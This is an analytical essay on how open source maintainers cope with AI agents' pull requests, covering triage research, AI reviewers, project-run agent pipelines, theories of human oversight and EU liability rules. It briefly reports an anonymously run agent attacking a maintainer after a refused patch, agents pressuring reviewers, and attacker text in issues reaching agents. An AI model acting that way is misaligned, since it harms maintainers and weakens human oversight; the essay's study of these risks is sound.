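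Behavioural filters flag new accounts, very large changes, or bursts of pull requests, without anyone needing to know the contributor. GitHub plans to automatically exempt people from its cap if they have an old enough account, belong to the right organisation, or have already had a pull request merged in that repository. Maintainers already check similar signals by hand.

A student who joins GitHub to send a first patch has the same short history as a throwaway account, so a filter on new accounts affects both. The student can still take part if the project only limits new accounts to one or two open pull requests, but not if it closes everything from those accounts.

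Afroz and colleagues call the long-term danger a "rigidity trap". Restricting outside contributions is easy and brings immediate relief, but projects also find their future maintainers among outside contributors. Since people take a long time to become regular contributors, a project can look healthy for years while fewer and fewer join. This is an argument rather than a measured result, though projects were already merging a smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests in 2025. The loss would be worst for a project with one tired maintainer, who would gain the most from the restrictions but also most needs a successor.

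Afroz and colleagues suggest instead that each contribution should require a little effort from the sender. A project could ask why the change is needed, or which other approaches the contributor tried. Answering should be easy for someone who has worked on the problem but tedious for someone sending fifty pull requests. They concede that nobody knows how quickly agents will learn to pass such tests.

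### Predicting which pull requests will take the most work

Another approach is to sort pull requests before anyone reads them. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 33,707 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 repositories. They counted a pull request as high-effort if it was in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments, and tried to predict which ones would be high-effort when they were opened.

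The model used the number of added and deleted lines, the number and type of files, how widely the changes were spread, the programming language and which agent wrote the code. It also used the length of the description and whether it contained a plan. It did not analyse what the code does.

Dao and colleagues trained the model on earlier pull requests and tested it on later ones, where it had an AUC of 0.96. This means it would rank a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If maintainers looked at only the 20% of pull requests that the model ranked highest, they would find 69% of the high-effort ones. For example, if 200 of 1,000 pull requests were high-effort, the top 200 would include 138 of them and 62 ordinary ones, and maintainers would miss the other 62 high-effort ones.

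Size alone achieved an AUC of 0.93 in the same test, compared with the model's 0.96, so a maintainer could get most of the benefit by sorting the queue by number of changed lines. On repositories the model had not seen before, its AUC fell to about 0.83. That is still useful, and much better than the 0.65 for size alone, but a project installing the model for the first time should expect a result closer to 0.83 than to 0.96.

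The data also contain many pull requests that probably received no review. Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests within a minute of opening, which is hardly enough time to read a description. In many of these cases the operator may have merged their own agent's work, although Dao and colleagues take the fast merges as evidence that agents do well on narrow tasks. The share merged within a minute was 42.9% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.1% for GitHub's Copilot, a gap that seems more likely to come from how people use the two tools than from the quality of their code. The model may therefore be partly predicting whether anybody would look at a pull request.

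Even a perfect forecast of review effort would not show whether a change was good, because a valuable feature can attract a long discussion and a harmful change merged without comment counts as low effort. The typical slop pull request is also small, and the model generally predicts that small changes will be easy to review. Dao and colleagues found that the high-effort pull requests the model missed were often small ones that looked safe and then stalled because the agent couldn't handle a reviewer's feedback.

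The model cannot detect malice, because none of its inputs reflects what the code is for. In xz, one subtle typo switched off a security feature, and a filter based on size would not have flagged the change. Dao and colleagues leave detecting subtle logic errors to future work.

The researchers recommend flagging agents' pull requests that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that come without a plan. The second rule would be easy to satisfy, since they detected plans by searching for words such as "plan:" and "steps:". They also worry that filtering by size would penalise large but necessary reorganisations of code, so they suggest exempting pull requests linked to an issue. The model seems best suited to helping maintainers choose what to read in their free time, and is a poor basis for closing pull requests unread.

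### What happened when maintainers added an AI reviewer

GitHub's AI reviewer, part of Copilot and launched in February 2025, reads the code and comments on particular lines, pointing out possible bugs and suggesting improvements. A person still decides whether to merge.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied the AI reviewer's effects in 3,937 repositories, mostly written in Python. Using data from March 2024 to February 2026, they compared 689 maintainers who began using the reviewer at different times with 1,902 who never used it. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more the first group's work changed after adoption than the work of maintainers who had not adopted it.

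After adopting the reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell back to their earlier level and eventually below that of the comparison group. Pull requests from bots kept rising. Human pull requests also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines and a third fewer changed files.

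Xu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer encouraged people to send more code and so added to maintainers' burden. That may be right, but maintainers chose when to switch it on, and some may have done so because a busy month was starting, which would produce the same increase. The study also counted only pull requests that maintainers reviewed, so the later decline could mean either that people contributed less or that maintainers left more contributions unreviewed.

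The rise in bot pull requests provides almost no evidence about AI agents, because most of the bots followed fixed rules, for instance to update dependencies. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they opened 1.7% of all the pull requests. The study counted an agent's code as human if a person submitted it from their own account.

Copilot's reviews may have sped up some decisions. At any given moment, a human's open pull request was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, though the advantage shrank as changes got larger. Bots' pull requests were 21.5% less likely to be merged after a Copilot review, but they were compared with all the pull requests that Copilot hadn't reviewed, including those from humans. The difference may just reflect that bots' pull requests are slower to merge.

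Xu and colleagues did not measure whether AI review reduced the number of faults that reached users, which matters more for oversight than speed does. Curl's experience suggests that it can help, since AI reviewers there often find a problem or two after the humans have finished. They are a useful addition to human review, but they also add to the work of fixing problems.

### Which measures practitioners say they would adopt

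Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and listed 11 strategies for coping with AI-generated contributions. They then asked 229 open source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The researchers rated the effort involved from the interviews.

| Strategy | Likely or very likely to adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated tests and checks | 73% | Low |
| Close submissions with obvious red flags unreviewed | 71% | Low |
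| Check that contributors understand their changes | 67% | Medium |
| Require disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low |
| Ask about intent or permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | 60% | Medium |
| Flag risky submissions by behaviour | 58% | Medium |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
| Judge the contributor's plan before, or instead of, the code | 43% | High |
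| Base trust on verified identity or endorsement | 39% | High |
| Rotate triage or share it with the community | 34% | High |

Effort seems to explain much of the ranking. For each of the four high-effort strategies, fewer than half of the respondents were likely to adopt it, while more than half were likely to adopt each of the other seven. Sharing triage came last, although it is the only strategy whose main purpose is to bring more people into the work. Afroz and colleagues note that it depends on finding contributors with the time, skill and willingness to help, and a project with one maintainer may have nobody to ask.

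Better tests, the most popular strategy, might not remove much slop, because maintainers rarely reject slop for failing to build, and a test can't easily detect that a change is pointless or breaks the project's rules. Better tests would still be worth having, since they catch faults in everyone's code and take few resources to run.

Opinion on AI reviewers was divided. One interviewee said, "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs", but a reviewer that is bad at recognising AI-written code can still be good at finding bugs in it.

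The survey recorded intentions, and nobody tested whether the strategies work. The respondents were self-selected and included contributors as well as maintainers.

### Projects that use their own agents instead

Some maintainers have decided they no longer need strangers' code. In January 2026 Steve Ruiz announced that tldraw, an online whiteboard, would automatically close pull requests from outside the team. Users could still report bugs and join discussions. According to AlternativeTo's *tldraw pauses external contributions*, the policy was to last until GitHub offered better controls over who could contribute. In September, after GitHub had introduced its cap, MacManus still listed tldraw among the projects refusing outside pull requests.

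Ruiz explains in *Stay away from my trash!* (2026) that he writes code with AI tools himself and that tldraw already accepts such code, so he was not objecting to AI. Open Source Ready's *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests* quotes him asking why he would want somebody else to write the code if writing it is the easy part. On this view, an outsider's most useful contribution is a clear description of a problem, which the maintainers can give to an agent they have set up themselves.

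Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue if it reports or fixes a bug, or a discussion if it proposes a feature. Flue's developer, Fred Schott, also created the web framework Astro. There, agents sort incoming issues, reproduce bugs and ask the user to confirm that a suggested fix works before a maintainer looks at it. Schott told MacManus that for five years issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them, and that this had completely changed in six months.

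The AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications from the cloud company Vercel, still accepts outside pull requests but gives much of the work to its own agents. By late June 2026 it had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Grammel and Dodds (2026), in *Building a software factory for AI SDK*, describe how the team responded with a set of agents, each with one job. They follow one request through the system:

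1. On 24 July a user asked for a way to exclude chosen websites from a search tool. One agent classified the request as a new feature.
2. A second agent wrote a small program to confirm that the feature was missing, then drew up a specification.
3. A third wrote the code, tried it on a live search with Wikipedia blocked, and opened a pull request.
4. A fourth reviewed the change, rated its risks as low or nonexistent, and approved it.
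5. Lars Grammel, one of the maintainers, read the agents' evidence and the code, and merged it.
6. The system then prepared versions of the change for two older releases, which Grammel also reviewed and merged.

About four weeks after the system went into use, its agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests the team merged each week, and open issues had fallen from 1,022 to 844. These are Vercel's own figures, and the company sells the cloud services the system runs on. Grammel and Dodds don't report how often the merged changes proved faulty.

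Volunteers can benefit as well. Ben Balter started a WordPress plugin for managing documents as a student in 2011, and by 2023 he had almost stopped working on it. Another volunteer, Neil James, kept it going, but it once went 14 months without a release. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) reports 756 commits between January and early November 2026, 478 of them by his agents. He says that he carefully read every change, that reviewing now takes minutes instead of evenings, and that he enjoys the unpaid work again.

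Jorge Castro of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, has had a different experience using agents to run Bluefin, a version of Linux. He told Biberovic (2026), in *You will be busier by a lot*, that shipping faster means more work for maintainers. The two accounts are compatible, because Balter was catching up on chores in a small plugin he had neglected for years, while a project that already had a steady stream of work may just take on more.

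### Who checks the maintainers' agents

Maintainers who run their own agents see the work from the operator's side, so they can check more than they could with a stranger's agent. In a video that MacManus quotes, Grammel said his team trusts a particular agent setup once it has a long record of fixing a certain type of bug. Maintainers would find it much harder to build such a record for a stranger's agent, because they never see its settings.

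The disadvantage is that the project loses a second person's check, since the same people now set the task and approve the result.

Vercel tries to replace the missing second opinion with another agent. In its template for other projects, *Software factory built on eve*, the coding and reviewing agents use models from different companies, and the reviewer can send the work back up to twice. This is a sensible precaution because two models may make different mistakes. But the reviewer judges the code against a plan that an agent also wrote. If the plan is wrong about what users need, code that matches it perfectly can still be wrong, and a person has to notice.

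At the AI SDK, a person approves every merge, but the agents' assessments help determine how closely that person reviews it. A correction to the documentation gets a quick look, and a new public feature gets a thorough review. This saves reviewers a lot of attention when the assessments are right, but a change is likely to get too little review when an agent underestimates its risk.

A project that refuses outside code still exposes its agents to outsiders, because the agents read what strangers write in issues. Grammel and Dodds assume that any of this text could come from an attacker, so in their design each agent works in an isolated environment with restricted network access and only the passwords and keys its task requires. A company with security engineers can build this, but a volunteer who connects an agent to a public issue tracker might not. By early 2026, attackers had already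 got into several projects through automated workflows.

Most of the checking on Balter's plugin depends on one volunteer's habits. His agents' 478 commits average about 11 a week, few enough for him to read. But the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed on GitHub approved agents' work more readily as they got used to it, and Balter has no employer or review team to notice if he starts to skim. The plugin runs on more than 2,000 websites, and the UK Ministry of Justice uses it for its intranet. In 2024 a developer there had to ask twice for a new release, so the Ministry is probably better off with a plugin that agents maintain and Balter checks than with one that nobody had time to update.

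## Does a volunteer's review meet the conditions for effective oversight?

A volunteer's review can be effective oversight of the code that enters a project, but not of the agents that send it. Maintainers can refuse any change and usually know their project better than anyone else. But they can't stop an agent, they see very little of how it works, and they never agreed to supervise it.

### What effective oversight requires

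Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of overseeing an AI system is to reduce risk. A person can do this reliably only if some action of theirs would prevent the harm, they know when to take it, they can go through with it, and they want to. This gives four conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | An overseer who lacks it |
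|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects | Someone whose stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it | Someone with only seconds to make sense of a warning |
| Self-control | The freedom and attention to choose any available action and carry it out | Someone whose mind wanders because watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull |
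| Fitting intentions | A genuine wish to reduce risks, balanced sensibly against other interests | A racist who overrules a university admissions system when it ranks people of colour highly |

An overseer has to meet all four conditions, but how fully depends on the situation. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible. By this account, an overseer who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a harm isn't responsible for failing to prevent it.

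The researchers were writing about high-risk AI systems, where an organisation gives somebody the job of oversight. They admit that their account is less helpful for deciding whether something counts as oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and maintainers don't fit their definition. They write that oversight "does not arise incidentally", because somebody has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in an organisation.

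That test seems too strict for judging whether a check does any good. Andres Freund found the xz backdoor by accident after noticing a slow login, and nobody had assigned him to look for it. The test is much better for judging whether other people can rely on a check, since nobody could have planned on Freund's discovery.

### Power over the code but not the agent

Maintainers have real power because they can refuse to merge a patch. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the overseer of an admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations and report problems to the company that provides it. A maintainer can disregard an agent's patch just as easily, but may have nobody to report problems to. Matplotlib's refusal, for example, didn't stop the anonymously run agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

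The power to refuse a patch is enough to prevent some harms but not others. A maintainer can keep a faulty patch out of their own project, but refusing it doesn't protect another project if the operator sends a similar patch there. Some harms also don't require a merge, such as the attack on Shambaugh, which his refusal may have provoked.

Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, from real options that are merely unattractive. The maintainer at Anaconda who gave in to an agent's plausible replies still had a real option to refuse, though refusing had become tiresome. But closing a pull request to stop an agent is a pseudo-option.

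### What maintainers can and can't know

An overseer needs only enough knowledge to do the job. Maintainers often know enough to judge whether a change suits their project, because they know its history and can run the code. They know much less about where the change came from.

In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, people said how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated tests had passed. For minor cleanup, 86.2% were likely to accept a human's change and 73.6% an AI-generated one. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%. Tests can easily miss a small change in behaviour, so someone reviewing refactoring depends more on the author having understood the code. The real gaps may be smaller, because the question about AI-generated changes specifically mentioned explanation from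 a human.

Many reviewers ask contributors for the knowledge they lack. Of the 200 people who described how their reviewing had changed, about 60% now look for things like the reason for a change, which parts a model generated, or who will maintain the code. One respondent asks "who reviewed the generated code and whether they tested it", which amounts to asking whether anyone has overseen the agent yet. The answer is only as reliable as the contributor, who may have a chatbot write it.

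Even an honest answer would cover only one patch. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, in which one person corrects individual outputs, another watches how the system behaves over many tasks and changes it if necessary, and a third enforces laws and contracts. A maintainer can do a version of the first job but little of the others. Most maintainers who heard from Kai Gritun would have seen a single pull request, and an outside security company had to describe the pattern.

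### Attention and intentions

Self-control in this sense includes the ability to keep one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that weaken it. Many maintainers say they are exhausted, though nobody has measured how many more faults they miss as a result. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) treats reviewers' time and expertise as a limited shared resource, which contributors can now use up faster than reviewers can supply it.

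AI-assisted changes don't always seem to get the extra scrutiny that reviewers say they give them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests written by people together with AI received significantly less feedback than those written by people alone. Contributors who owned less of a project's code also got faster approval and lighter reviews than core members. They may simply have sent easier changes, but one would hope for closer review of their work if strangers are the main worry.

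Volunteers have one advantage over employees because no manager can order them to clear the review queue by a deadline. A tired volunteer can stop reviewing, and bad code stays out in the meantime. But the four conditions describe how well someone oversees a system while they are doing it, and don't require them to keep doing it.

Agents can also make it harder for maintainers to say no. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must justify overruling a system may accept a doubtful result if they can't think of a good explanation for rejecting it. A maintainer who has to answer every objection from a tireless agent, or who fears a blog post about the refusal, is in a similar position.

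Most maintainers intend their project to work and its users to be safe. Those intentions are fitting enough for judging code, but they differ from an overseer's when an agent that behaves badly elsewhere sends a good patch. Merging the patch serves the project, while an overseer would ask whether the agent should still be running. Maintainers who run agents themselves have what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict, because they want the agent's work finished and also have to find fault with it. In the extreme case, the attacker known as Jia Tan became a maintainer of xz and had the power, knowledge and self-control to protect its users, but used them to attack those users instead.

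*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that a motivating and satisfying role could make an overseer more likely to have fitting intentions. Nobody designed the maintainer's role for overseeing agents, and agents have, if anything, made it less satisfying, according to the maintainers at EuroPython who missed dealing with people.

### The argument from consent

Even a volunteer who met all four conditions might not be someone that others may rely on. The argument from consent explains why. In the invented example of a library that reads dates, it runs as follows:

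1. By running the library, the maintainer agreed to decide what goes into its code.
2. Overseeing agents is a different job. It means watching what an agent does, in other projects too, and stopping it when necessary, for the sake of everyone it affects.
3. Agreeing to one job isn't agreeing to another, even if some of the work, such as reading a patch, belongs to both.
4. The maintainer didn't set the agent running, so without agreeing to oversee it they have no duty to do so.
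5. Without a duty, there is no standard that their checking has to meet and no promise that it will continue.
6. Other people therefore can't count on it. An operator who leaves the checking to the maintainer is relying on work that nobody undertook to do, and so is a company that assumes somebody upstream has done it.

Step 4 is the easiest to challenge, because people have some duties they never agreed to. A maintainer who discovers that an agent is spreading malicious code should probably warn other projects, just as a passer-by who sees a fire should call for help. But this is a duty to act on what one happens to discover, when doing so requires little sacrifice, and it doesn't oblige anyone to search for problems regularly.

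Step 6 depends on whether "count on" means "be entitled to" or "expect". The argument shows that other people aren't entitled to maintainers' checking, but they could still be right to expect it, since most maintainers do keep reviewing. The difference became visible during curl's month without vulnerability reports. Curl had promised service to companies with support contracts, while everyone else had been relying on the maintainers' habit of reviewing.

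### Whether maintainers have agreed after all

There is some evidence that maintainers chose to be gatekeepers. They published their code and invited contributions, and many have left pull requests open even though GitHub lets them turn the feature off. But leaving a default setting unchanged is only weak evidence of consent. *On Autopilot?* found that 86.9% of the projects it studied had no guidelines on using agents.

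Written policies are better evidence, and they usually attach conditions. LLVM requires contributors to read and review everything a model has generated before asking anyone else to look at it, and to be able to answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* describes this as more demanding than the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, which requires the capacity for oversight but no proof that anyone understands the output. LLVM's maintainers have thus agreed to check AI-generated code after the contributor has, but they become the first to check it when an operator submits it unread.

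Rahman and colleagues describe review as an implicit social contract, in which contributors make a change easy to review and reviewers give it their limited attention. Of 128 people who wrote about unequal effort, 43% described strain or frustration at having work passed on to them. One said it felt like being treated as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot". Maintainers chose their role, which makes it fair for contributors to rely on them if they make their changes easy to review, but does little to justify that reliance if they don't.

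Maintainers have their own reasons to review code, whoever wrote it, so a company that benefits from their reviews isn't necessarily exploiting them. But those reasons may justify much less checking than users need. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two more hours of checking would cut the chance of a serious fault from 2% to 1%. If the fault would take the maintainer ten hours to repair and make users lose 10,000 hours between them, the extra checking would save the maintainer six minutes on average and save users 100 hours. Many maintainers would do the checking anyway because they care about their users, but then the safety of the software depends on their generosity. Relying on maintainers' own reasons to review often works, and a company that merely uses the code may be justified in doing so. That justification is less convincing for an operator whose agent adds to the maintainers'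 work.

The last reply is that maintainers are free to refuse or leave, and projects such as tldraw do refuse outsiders' code. It matters that nobody is forcing volunteers to check agents' work. But this freedom makes the reliance problem worse, because others can depend less on maintainers who can easily leave.

Leaving is also harder and riskier than the reply suggests. Curl's maintainers felt responsible for their software, and a maintainer who hands over a project may hand it to an attacker, as happened with event-stream. Successors may become harder to find. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, warn that communities may become worse at renewing themselves if agents do the work outsiders used to do.

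If maintainers have no duty to oversee agents, the operator is the obvious person to have one. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that approving each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of having an agent, while looking only at overall patterns can reveal harm too late. They want whoever deploys an agent to do more of the oversight in advance, by setting its rules and values and deciding when it must stop and ask. That person should afterwards inspect what happened and improve the rules, and should have to answer for the results even if they weren't at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

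This would partly settle the Matplotlib case without establishing whether the operator ordered the attack. The operator could have told the agent to ask before publishing anything about a named person. Rules set in advance can fail too, since an agent may misread or ignore them. But the operator can at least see and change the rules, and the maintainer can do neither.

### Who gets the blame

People may hold maintainers responsible for an agent's mistakes whether or not the maintainers had a duty to catch them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

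One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters. After an Air France jet crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, coverage similarly focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed sensors on that model and had begun to replace them.

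The human operator isn't always blamed. When a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the news coverage, which left time to find the cause. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, and her cases suggest that the people blamed are those who seem to have been able to prevent it.

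A maintainer who merged an agent's harmful patch could easily look like such a person. The project's public history would show who merged it, while the agent's operator might be anonymous. But after the xz attack, GitHub suspended Collin's account for only a few days, and other developers defended him. Adam Williamson, in his account of the Fedora case, hardly treats the maintainer as the culprit either. So far the crumple zone is more a risk for maintainers than an established pattern.

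The closest parallel among Elish's cases is Google's driverless test cars between 2015 and 2017. Google's announcements attributed nearly all of the cars' collisions to human drivers, and a surprising number were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. Like maintainers, those drivers had to deal with an automated system that someone else was operating.

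Maintainers do have more control over a merge than those drivers had over Google's cars. They can take as long as they like and ask for more evidence, so it is fair to give them some blame for a careless merge, but not for a fault they could not reasonably have known about.

Two experiments together suggest how a maintainer could be blamed for something that felt largely out of their hands. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold a human more responsible for a shared wrong when their teammate is an AI than when it is another human. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their actions and its crash, than those who had a choice. Neither experiment involved software maintainers, who might judge themselves more harshly because the project is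 their own.

AI providers may encourage this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for harm. In its example, a nurse gets the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines.

### When review provides false reassurance

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that, under all three approaches, people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it makes unsafe systems seem acceptable and shifts accountability to frontline staff.

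Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false match. The police chief and the companies that made the system blamed sloppy investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly applies only partly to maintainers. Much of it concerns predictions that nobody can test on the spot, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Maintainers can run the code, and Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more maintenance where projects skipped review, which suggests that review does some good. But Green also points out that organisations adopt automated systems because they outperform people, and then ask those same people to check the results. Maintainers will face this problem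 more often as agents become better programmers than their reviewers.

The criticism about false reassurance fits maintainers better, although Green is writing about official policies. An operator can leave an agent unattended without any such policy, assuming that maintainers will reject its bad patches. A company can be reassured in the same way because agents' pull requests go through the normal review process, even if nobody does much reviewing. Green argues that even oversight that worked would make it harder to question the use of a harmful system. If a volunteer caught every fault, sending unread patches would look safe, even though reviewing them would still take up the volunteer's evenings.

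Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, government agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that any human checks will work, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. By the same standard, a company that wanted to treat maintainers' review as a safeguard for its agents would first have to show that maintainers catch the faults that matter. Nobody has that evidence yet. The company would also need the projects' approval, which is much easier to seek, because it can ask maintainers whether they are willing to check an agent's work, and on what terms, before sending it.

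## Who is legally responsible for the checking, and who pays for it?

Volunteers who give their software away owe its users almost no legal duty to check it. From December 2027, companies will have to check the open source components in products they sell in the European Union. Operators of AI agents have no comparable duty to check a patch before sending it to a volunteer. Grants pay for some maintainers' security work, but they reach only a small share of the projects that companies depend on.

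### What "as is" means

Most open source licences let people use the code on condition that they accept the risk. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides software "as is", and other popular licences have similar clauses. The clause disclaims warranties, which are promises about quality. These include promises the law would otherwise assume a seller had made, such as that the software is fit for its purpose. The clause also rules out liability, so a user who loses money because of a fault can't recover it from the authors. Courts in many countries won't let someone who caused harm deliberately rely on such a clause, so it probably wouldn't have protected the attacker at xz.

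Contributors normally offer their patches under the project's own licence. In the invented date library example, the operator therefore gives the maintainer the agent's fix "as is", and the maintainer passes it on to companies on the same terms, so neither has promised that anyone read it.

Depierre (2022), in *I am not a supplier*, concludes from this clause that volunteers aren't part of a supply chain. A car manufacturer has contracts with the firms that make its seats and cables, and works on those relationships for years, while a volunteer has no business relationship with the companies that download a library. Yet people who worry about the software supply chain want volunteers to follow rules on testing, releases and account security. Depierre, who maintains open source libraries, rejects such rules for unpaid work but would happily become a supplier if companies paid a fair price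 under a different licence.

His argument about duties is more convincing than his argument about the supply chain, because code does travel from volunteers to companies, and a company needs to know where its code came from, whatever it calls the people who wrote it. Wheeler, of the Linux Foundation, suggests calling an open source project a "source", because a lake can be a water source without being a water supplier. A town that draws water from a lake still has to test it, since nobody has promised that it is clean. The EU's software rules treat companies that use open source code in much the same way.

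### Who falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software products. It covers only products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which leaves out most volunteers. The European Commission issued guidance on the harder cases in July 2026, but it isn't legally binding. The law firm Orrick summarises the guidance in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

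| Who | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Someone who sends code to a project they don't control | Outside it |
| A volunteer who publishes free software and makes no money from it | Outside it |
| Anyone who charges for the software itself | Manufacturer |
| An individual with a paid version and a free version | Manufacturer of the paid version only |
| An organisation with a paid version and a free version | Manufacturer of the paid version, steward of the free one |
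| A company that builds free software into a product it sells | Manufacturer of the whole product |

Volunteers can accept some money without becoming manufacturers. The Act's introductory text mentions donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. According to Orrick, the guidance is more relaxed, and a donation link doesn't show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs, unless people effectively have to donate to get the software. Offering paid support separately doesn't bring free software under the Act either.

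An open source steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. Some foundations qualify, but an individual can't be a steward. Stewards must have a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must cooperate with the authorities and, depending on their role, report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. *Art. 24 CRA*, an annotated copy of the text by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for all these duties.

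Few volunteers will have a steward to support them. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that, according to a working group on the law, most open source projects have no company or foundation supporting them. An industry coalition quoted by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law complains that the guidance doesn't clearly exempt organisations that give only incidental support. An organisation unsure whether it is exempt might decide that helping a small project isn't worth the legal risk.

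### What manufacturers have to check

Manufacturers must exercise due diligence, or reasonable care, so that the components they use don't make their products insecure. This includes free components from volunteers who are outside the Act themselves. The riskier the component, the more a manufacturer has to do. The Act suggests four kinds of check:

- whether the component has a CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules
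- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

A manufacturer that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The first three checks would probably not have stopped the xz backdoor. A free library outside the Act has no CE marking, xz was publishing new releases, and nobody had yet reported the backdoor to a database. Extra testing might have exposed it, as Freund's performance measurements did by accident. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) add options such as isolating high-risk components from the rest of a product. Neither list includes checking whether a second person reviewed the component's code, or whether an agent wrote it. A careful manufacturer could still ask, because the lists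 are only examples.

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maintainer, deal with the problem in its own product, and share any patch it writes. If the maintainer doesn't help, the European Commission expects the manufacturer to disable the affected function, replace the component or write its own patch. So if a volunteer project stops taking reports for a month, as curl did, its commercial users remain responsible for their own products.

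These duties could help maintainers or add to their work. A company that used to send only a complaint may now have to send a fix as well. But if many companies find the same flaw, each would have to report it, and the maintainer would receive duplicate reports and competing patches, some probably written by agents. The Act doesn't oblige the maintainer to accept any of them.

Most of these duties are still a year away. As of December 2026, the main one in force is reporting, which began on 11 September. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from Ireland's NCSC, explains that the reporting duty covers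 flaws in other people's components once the manufacturer has confirmed that its own product is affected.

The due diligence duty begins on 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. A company must already report that attackers are exploiting a volunteer's library in its product, but this law doesn't yet require it to have checked the library first.

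### Why the AI Act doesn't cover maintainers' reviews

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Many maintainers have the competence and have authority over their own projects. But operators don't train them to oversee agents, and rarely give them any support.

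The rule doesn't normally protect maintainers, partly because it covers only high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that this classification depends on a system's intended purpose and how people use it. An agent that fixes bugs in a date library wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

Second, the duty falls on the deployer. The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, covers anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. An agent's operator might fit that definition, but a maintainer who receives the agent's pull request doesn't, because they aren't using the agent and have no authority over it.

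Deployers don't have to comply yet, even for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

### What an agent's operator could be liable for

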